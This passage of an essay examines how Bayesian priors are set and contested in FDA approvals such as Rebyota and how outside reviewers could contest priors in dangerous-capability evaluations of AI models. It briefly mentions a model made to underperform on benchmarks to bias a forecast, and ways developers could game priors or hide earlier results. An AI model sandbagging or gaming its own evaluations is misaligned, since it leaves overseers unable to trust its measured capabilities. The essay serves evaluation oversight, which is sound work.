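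### A missed cut-off and an approval

Before the analysis, the FDA had concluded that a result above the higher cut-off would be enough to demonstrate effectiveness. When the result fell short, the reviewers considered other evidence. Wang lists the severity of the disease, the shortage of treatments and the difficulty of recruiting for another placebo-controlled trial. The reviewers also noted that success rates in phase 3 were similar to those in trials without a placebo group and in trials of other stool transplants.

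The FDA's advisory committee voted 13 to 4 that the data supported Rebyota's effectiveness, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Advisory Committee Gives Positive Vote for Microbiota-Based C. Diff Therapy*. In Healio's *FDA panel votes in favor of fecal transplant therapy* (2022), Holly Janes, a biostatistician who voted against, describes the statistical evidence as relatively weak. The FDA approved Rebyota on November 30, 2022.

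The decision rule therefore did not determine the FDA's decision, but it made the shortfall visible, so the FDA had to give its other reasons in public. Without a cut-off fixed in advance, a probability of 99.1% would have sounded overwhelming. The 2026 draft guidance uses Rebyota as its first example of borrowing and says the analysis supported the product's effectiveness, but does not mention the higher cut-off.

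### Medical devices and the false-positive rate

The FDA has a longer record with Bayesian trials of medical devices, for which it issued final guidance in 2010. It argued there that because most devices act physically and locally, results from one generation of a device can often predict those of the next if the changes are minor. Device generations are probably the closest parallel in medicine to successive versions of an AI model, although further training can be a major change.

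One way to measure a prior's influence is to calculate how far borrowing raises the false-positive rate above its usual level of 2.5%. For this method, the FDA cites *Experience with reviewing Bayesian medical device trials*, a 2007 paper by Gene Pennello and Laura Thompson of the FDA.

For Rebyota, the increase in the false-positive rate could have been large. By a rough calculation, the trial would have passed the lower cut-off about 17% of the time if the phase 2 data had counted in full and the true phase 3 success rate had been 62.4% with or without the product. The actual model could give the phase 2 data less than full weight, so its false-positive rate was probably lower.

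In its 2026 draft, the FDA advises against measuring influence this way. It argues that a company that borrows from earlier results assumes they are relevant, so judging the prior by what would happen if the drug had no effect makes little sense. It adds that dynamic methods limit the harm by borrowing less when the new results show little effect.

These arguments are weaker to an outside reviewer, who may doubt the company's assumption and would then want to know how often the design fails if that assumption is wrong. The Rebyota trial also shows that dynamic borrowing can remain strong when the trials appear to differ. The FDA is still right that the false-positive rate is an incomplete measure, because it describes the prior's effect at only one true value.

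### Objections to the FDA's approach

Like Arjas and Gasbarra, the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to false-positive rates. According to Ji, Harrell thinks this causes conceptual and practical confusion. Under the FDA's draft, a company can leave the false-positive rate uncontrolled only if the agency agrees.

The Rebyota trial illustrates the confusion that worries Harrell. Rebiotix based its cut-offs on false-positive rates without borrowing, but compared them with probabilities that included borrowing. The 97.5% cut-off therefore did not limit the false-positive rate to 2.5%. Passing it meant that the chance of an ineffective product was below 2.5% only if one accepted the prior.

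A more familiar objection is that priors bring subjective judgement into the analysis. Ji replies that conventional trials also depend on such judgements, which are hidden in their design. To choose a sample size, for example, researchers must assume a success rate for the control group and a plausible effect. Hong and colleagues' trial, which lost much of its power because the assumed completion rate was far too high, supports this reply. But while a wrong assumption about sample size makes a trial less informative, a wrong prior can also bias its result.

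The hardest question is how similar two studies must be to justify a given amount of borrowing. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE) raised it in comments on the draft, and also asked how companies should quantify their uncertainty about differences between studies. ISPE asked the FDA to clarify whether Rebyota's trial had borrowed data on both the treatment and the placebo. The trial had borrowed both, and the placebo data mattered more.

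Berry Consultants' *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (2026) also treats the central trade-off as depending on how similar the trials are, since borrowing improves the conclusions only if they match. The firm has an interest in the subject. The FDA's transcript of the advisory committee meeting lists the firm's statistician Scott Berry among the speakers for Rebiotix.

The FDA's draft contains no formula for turning similarity into a discount. It leaves the choice to disease specialists and statisticians, working together and in discussion with the agency. Even the most detailed guidance on priors therefore leaves the most influential number to negotiation, though this may be unavoidable.

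### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI developers could adopt most of the FDA's recommendations with few changes. They could publish the full prior, list the sources they used and rejected, report the prior effective sample size and release the simulation code. Deciding how to borrow while blind to the earlier results would be harder, because a developer already knows how its previous models scored. The developer could instead adopt one borrowing rule for all future releases, so that it could not choose a discount to suit a particular model.

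A drug company searching for unfavourable evidence has to look for signs that its drug does not work. A developer that wants to release a model without further safeguards would instead have to look for signs that the model can do the dangerous task. Its search should cover successes in informal testing, results from outside evaluators and high scores by comparable models from other companies.

Borrowing is harder to defend for AI evaluations than for drug trials. The FDA accepted the Rebyota trials as exchangeable partly because both tested the same product, even though their placebo groups differed by 18 points. AI evaluators can give two model versions the same tasks, but the versions are different products. A developer therefore can't use the FDA's main argument for exchangeability to justify borrowing an old version's success rate, though it has a better case for borrowing estimates of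 task difficulty.

A cautious prior for a dangerous AI capability also leans in the opposite direction from one for a drug. In a drug trial, the company has to demonstrate a benefit, so a sceptical prior assumes the effect is small. The FDA suggests such a prior when, for example, several closely related drugs have failed. Overlooking a dangerous capability is the worse mistake in an AI evaluation, so a cautious prior assumes the capability is present. This would be most appropriate when several comparable AI models have already shown it.

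Suppose an AI model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts and the threshold is a 50% success rate. The table compares three priors. The sceptical and cautious ones each carry as much weight as ten attempts.

| Prior | Mean success rate before the test | Probability of exceeding 50% after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 7% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% |
| Cautious, Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 77% |

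A developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would add safeguards when this probability exceeds 9.1%. It would therefore add them under the uniform or cautious prior, but not under the sceptical one. A developer that copied the drug-trial convention would be assuming that its model was safe.

The same reversal applies to stopping early. The FDA suggests that drug companies could use an optimistic prior to avoid abandoning a trial too soon when the first results are poor. The equivalent mistake in AI evaluation is clearing a model after a few failed attempts, and a prior that assumes the capability is present protects against it. But a developer that combines a cautious prior with a low capability threshold, and acts even when the probability of exceeding that threshold is low, might add safeguards to almost every model.

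The largest difference between drug review and AI evaluation is the reviewer's power. Rebiotix had to repeat its analysis when the FDA asked, because it could not sell Rebyota without approval. An outside evaluator often cannot stop the release of an AI model, so the developer has less reason to change a prior that the evaluator considers too favourable.

This power also affects who may overrule the plan. When Rebyota missed the higher cut-off, a public agency decided that the other evidence was sufficient. Anthropic likewise decided that its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not crossed a threshold despite scoring above the cut-off. Both judgements may have been correct, but a company that benefits from the answer has a conflict of interest.

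The FDA's process is also slow compared with AI development, where companies release new models every few months. Rebyota was approved more than five years after its phase 3 trial began in July 2017. Reviewers of a capability evaluation would probably have to agree on the statistical model and the prior for a series of releases, then check at each release whether the reasons for that prior still held.

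## How outside reviewers could contest a prior

Outside reviewers of a capability evaluation usually can't withhold approval as the FDA can, but they can show how much the evaluation's conclusion depends on the prior. After 20 attempts, the conclusion can still depend almost entirely on the prior.

### A dispute over 20 attempts

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model's success rate on a dangerous task exceeds 30%, and the model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer expected a rate of about 10% and uses a Beta(2, 18) prior. A worried reviewer expected about 40% and prefers Beta(8, 12). Each prior carries as much weight as the 20 test attempts. The table shows the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% under each prior and under a uniform one.

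| Results | Developer, Beta(2, 18) | Uniform | Reviewer, Beta(8, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1.0% | 70% | 82% |
| 4 successes in 20 | 1.1% | 20% | 48% |
| 20 successes in 100 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 40 successes in 200 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when this probability exceeds 9.1%. After 20 attempts, it would add safeguards under either of the other priors but not under its own. The result doesn't show whose expectation was better, because four successes had similar probabilities under the developer's prior (8.5%) and the reviewer's (6.2%).

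The test also hardly changed the developer's probability, because the estimated success rate rose from 10% to 15% while the uncertainty shrank, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Anyone who saw only the final 1.1% might think the test had been reassuring, when the low probability came from the prior.

More attempts would settle the disagreement. If the model kept succeeding 20% of the time, about 80 attempts would bring even the reviewer's probability below 9.1%, and 200 would bring all three probabilities below 1%. At hundreds of dollars per attempt, the extra 180 would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a large developer can probably afford. Adding participants to a laboratory trial is much harder. More attempts at one task also provide little information about other tasks, so disputes about priors will remain wherever the number of tasks is small.

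### Agreeing on a set of priors

Medical statisticians have dealt with such disputes for decades. In 1989 Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse, commenting on a small trial of life support for newborns, proposed analysing the results under a "community of priors" that covers the range of reasonable opinion. David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar developed the idea for clinical trials in 1994. In their approach, a trial stops early for benefit only if the results would convince a sceptic, and stops early for lack of benefit only if they would discourage an enthusiast.

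Under the equivalent rule for a dangerous capability, the developer would clear a model only if the probability was below the cut-off even under the most pessimistic prior in the set. The developer would add safeguards once the probability was above the cut-off even under the most optimistic prior. Otherwise, the developer would run more attempts. In the worked dispute, the developer would need to continue after 20 attempts and could stop after 100.

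A developer could game this rule by proposing priors that only look different. Beta(1, 9), Beta(2, 18) and Beta(3, 27) have weights of 10, 20 and 30 attempts, but all have a mean of 10%. After 4 successes in 20 attempts, they give probabilities between 0.3% and 3.8%, so the developer could report that the verdict was the same under every prior it tried.

A reviewer could abuse the rule too, by submitting a prior that no practical test could outweigh. Beta(80, 120) has the same mean as the reviewer's original prior but ten times the weight. Even after 40 successes in 200 attempts, it leaves a 49% probability that the rate exceeds 30%. To prevent this, the plan could cap every prior's weight at the planned number of attempts and require both sides to submit their priors before the run.

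In a hierarchical model, the set also has to include different priors for σ, and it may need different model structures. Varying the priors within a single structure would not have revealed why Moss and Barry disagreed so widely about METR's time horizons.

### Finding the prior that would change the verdict

Reverse-Bayes analysis starts from the data and a conclusion and works out which prior would lead to that conclusion. Robert Matthews developed a version for clinical trials in 2001, and Leonhard Held and others have extended it. Matthews's version calculates how sceptical a person would have to be to remain unconvinced by a statistically significant effect.

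Suppose the 95% interval for an effect on the log scale runs from L to U, with both ends above zero. The sceptic's prior is normal and centred on zero, and 95% of it lies between −S and S. The sceptic's posterior interval just reaches zero when

S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL)).

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices on computer-based tasks, the odds ratio for LLM access was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The formula gives S = 0.17, which corresponds to odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.18. A sceptic could remain unconvinced only if they had been 95% sure beforehand that the odds ratio was in that range. This calculation assumes the published interval is correct. If the interval should be wider, someone less sceptical could also remain unconvinced.

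An evaluator can do the same for a capability threshold by trying different priors. In the worked dispute, if the prior keeps its weight of 20 attempts but its mean rises from the developer's 10% to about 22%, the probability passes 9.1% and the developer has to act. After 40 successes in 200 attempts, the mean would have to reach about 86% before the developer had to act. Outsiders can judge whether these means are plausible without settling on a prior of their own. Few would call 22% a far-fetched expectation for a new model, but 86% would need strong evidence.

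A developer or reviewer could choose to vary whichever part of the prior favors their case. If the mean stays at 10% and the weight varies, a prior with the weight of only about three attempts is enough to bring the probability down to 9.1%. A developer could present this as proof that its verdict depends little on the prior, while a reviewer could cite the 22% as proof that the verdict is fragile. Both calculations are correct, so the plan should require both.

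### Asking experts for a prior

If neither side trusts the other's prior, they can ask experts. Structured elicitation, which is common in engineering and health economics, uses a fixed procedure to turn expert opinion into a distribution. In the Sheffield framework of Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, a facilitator first gives every expert the same summary of the evidence. Each expert privately gives a median and a few other points of the distribution. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on the distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold. Roger Cooke's method instead weights the experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the facilitator knows.

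Small differences in an expert's answers can change the result. Suppose an expert thinks the success rate is as likely to be above 18% as below it, and has a 5% chance of being above 43%. A Beta(2, 8) prior fits these answers and carries as much weight as ten attempts. If the expert had said 34% instead of 43%, the fitted prior would have been about Beta(4, 17), which carries as much weight as 21 attempts. After 4 successes in 20 attempts, the probability that the success rate exceeds 30% is 9.3% with the first prior, just above the 9.1% cut-off, and 5.5% with the second, below it. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and in this example that would be enough to clear the model.

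Whoever chooses the experts also has a lot of influence over the prior. In the forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, virologists and superforecasters gave very different completion rates. A developer could choose optimistic experts or leave worrying results out of the evidence summary, and a reviewer could nominate colleagues known to be alarmed. Letting each side nominate half of the panel and publishing every expert's answers would limit both.

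Unpublished results from earlier AI models would make good test questions for Cooke's method, since they resemble the quantity in dispute. The developer's staff would have to skip those questions, because some of them would know the answers.

### Whose prior decides

The developer and the reviewer may still have different priors after elicitation, so the plan needs a rule for choosing between them. A rule that always uses the developer's prior leaves the reviewer able only to comment, while one that always uses the prior implying greater risk gives the reviewer a veto and a reason to exaggerate.

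The result of averaging the two sides' priors depends on the method, even though averaging looks fair. In the worked dispute, a mixture that gives each prior half the weight gives a 21% probability of exceeding 30%. A geometric average, which multiplies the two densities and takes the square root, produces a Beta(5, 15) prior and a probability of 13%.

Exaggeration affects the two averages very differently. Suppose the developer expects its prior to be averaged with the reviewer's and submits Beta(1, 39), which has a mean of 2.5% and a weight of 40 attempts. The probability falls below 2% with the geometric average, which gives the developer the verdict it wanted, but rises to 43% with the mixture. Four successes were so improbable under the exaggerated prior that the reviewer's prior gets 89% of the weight in the mixture. A mixture is therefore safer, although it exposes exaggeration only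 when the test results contradict the exaggerated prior.

Another option is final-offer arbitration, which is used in wage disputes. The arbitrator must choose one side's proposal without changing it, which gives both sides a reason to be moderate. A government institute could choose between the original prior and the reviewers' alternative in this way. It would have to decide before the evaluation is run, or the result would influence its choice.

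Parts of a threshold may also be easier to agree on than the whole. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked variables with their own probabilities, and illustrates the method with AI-assisted phishing. Reviewers could then contest one variable at a time. But a developer could add steps to make the overall probability look small. An attack that needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has only about a 3% chance of succeeding.

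### Proposals for registering and reviewing plans

These rules work only if both sides commit to them before the run and somebody can verify that they did. Public registration is awkward for dangerous capabilities because the protocol may contain hazardous details. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that national institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute host a secure preregistration track. Evaluators would deposit their plans in access-controlled repositories, and independent experts would review the methods before data collection. It also recommends that funders make preregistration a condition of grants.

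Scientific journals have tried a similar sequence with Registered Reports, where reviewers assess the methods and the journal accepts the paper before the results exist. The secure track for AI evaluations is still a proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues designed it for trials that measure how much AI helps people do harm. They recommend classical statistics for these trials, such as aiming for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Extending the review to priors would be a natural step, since reviewers would already be questioning the assumed size of that effect.

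They also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human trials, and having national institutes run shared forecasting models on data from many developers. The forecast and its error could serve as a prior for the next trial that neither side chose. A developer could still influence the prior by making its model underperform on the benchmarks, and the error would be large at first because so few human trials exist.

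Reuel and colleagues' checklist for Evaluation Cards, based on a review of 52 papers, covers more of the plan. Evaluators following it would register hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations after building the evaluation but before running it. They would also check the tasks and scoring code beforehand, record how well they expect the model to perform, and explain how that expectation will constrain their interpretation of the results. A prior would be a precise way to do the last of these. The checklist is not yet a standard, and Reuel and colleagues are using it to gather expert opinion on what a standard should contain.

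Registering a plan before the run still leaves loopholes. A developer could register several plans and later cite the one that gave the best result, unless reviewers can see every entry in the registry. If a company tests its models throughout training, a plan registered the day before the official run might also follow months of results on the same tasks, so the plan should list every earlier run.

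### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Reviewers need access to the developer as well as to a registry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the non-profit that produced the time-horizon estimates. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to examine that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

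Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR evaluators publish. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

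The newer terms led to far more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and to state whether its findings depended on it. So if a developer based a prior on such evidence, an evaluator could tell the public whether the prior seemed reasonable, but the public could not recalculate it.

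The same access led to a dispute over a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" could mean a probability of 10% or of 60%. If both sides had stated their priors and registered a cut-off, readers could have seen whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much evidence should trigger action.

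OpenAI has several smaller arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and dispute resolution.

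Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to reviewing an analysis plan. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site examining the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. These evaluations concern behaviours such as deception rather than capability thresholds, but an evaluator could review priors under a similar arrangement.

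Reviewers and developers can also disagree about the scope of a review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on training, evaluations and internal deployment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Other researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

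NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. A reviewer who wants to contest a prior should therefore make sure the agreement lists the analysis plan, the prior and the earlier results, rather than rely on a general promise of access.

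A reviewer paid by the company it evaluates also has a reason to submit a mild prior. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets.

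### When the developer holds the earlier results

An informative prior is usually based on earlier test results, and the developer has most of them. Both priors in the worked dispute could have come from real tests, since a uniform prior becomes Beta(2, 18) after 1 success in 18 attempts and Beta(8, 12) after 7 in 18. If the developer had obtained these results from two earlier checkpoints and showed the reviewer only the first, its prior would be misleading even though it was fully documented.

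Outsiders can rarely check such a prior against public data. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, mostly by developers, of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. Without a sample size, outsiders cannot calculate how many attempts a prior based on those results should count as.

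*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of disclosure for a developer's internal results. At the lowest, the developer only makes assertions about its results, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, which would let a reviewer check a prior's weight. The highest adds full reports and transcripts. A reviewer would probably need that level, along with a complete list of runs, to notice that a checkpoint was missing.

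Reviewers may also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers do not need the finished AI model to assess a prior, so they could start weeks earlier with the plan, the simulation code and the old results.

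Developers have shared confidential results with outsiders before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about capabilities. The companies could redact material or withdraw. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, and METR also reviewed the redactions in the public version. A reviewer could check a prior this way and certify its mean and weight without publishing the results behind it.

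In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is enough. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and that AI companies seldom make structured claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. With a certified prior, the public would still have to trust the reviewer. But reverse-Bayes analysis and a set of public priors require only the new test's successes and failures, so a developer could publish both while keeping its earlier results confidential.

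A default rule could encourage disclosure. Earlier results could lower the probability of exceeding the threshold only if a reviewer had seen all of them. Otherwise, the analysis would use a uniform prior. In the worked dispute, keeping the old results secret would raise the probability from the developer's 1.1% to 20%. The rule should still let a reviewer who learned of high earlier scores use them to justify a prior that gives a higher probability of exceeding the threshold, so that a developer could not use the rule to hide those scores.

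The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its earlier results before the run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. A reviewer could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the file, but not that the file contained all the earlier results.

### What a reviewable plan contains

The published checklists and the FDA's draft guidance already cover most of what a reviewer needs. Between them, they support including these items:

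1. The capability threshold, the action that follows from crossing it and the person who makes the decision.
2. The tasks, the wider population they represent and the grounds for excluding any of them.
3. The exact model version, prompts, scaffold and token budget, with the date when work on the prompts ends.
4. The number of attempts at each task, the planned looks at the data and the rules for stopping.
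5. The statistical model, as equations and working code, and the procedure if the computation fails.
6. Every prior in full, with its effective sample size and the probability of exceeding the threshold before any new data.
7. All relevant earlier results, including those the analysis leaves out, with the reasons and the discount for each source it borrows from.
8. The quantity that has to exceed the threshold, the probability that triggers action and the error rates found by simulation, including under pessimistic design priors.
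9. The permitted deviations, and a commitment to report results with and without any later correction.

The disputes described above suggest several additions, which are inferences and not published requirements:

10. The reviewer's own prior, submitted before the run, and a cap on the weight of every prior.
11. A rule for disagreement. In the worked dispute, this could be to continue to 80 attempts if the priors lead to different decisions after 20, and then to use an equal mixture of the two. The simulations should include this extra look at the data.
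12. A reverse-Bayes calculation that varies both the mean and the weight of the prior.
13. The default prior that applies if reviewers cannot inspect the earlier results.
14. A dated entry in a registry that shows reviewers every plan the developer has filed and every earlier run on the same tasks.
15. The material the developer may redact, and the reviewer's right to state whether the verdict depends on it.
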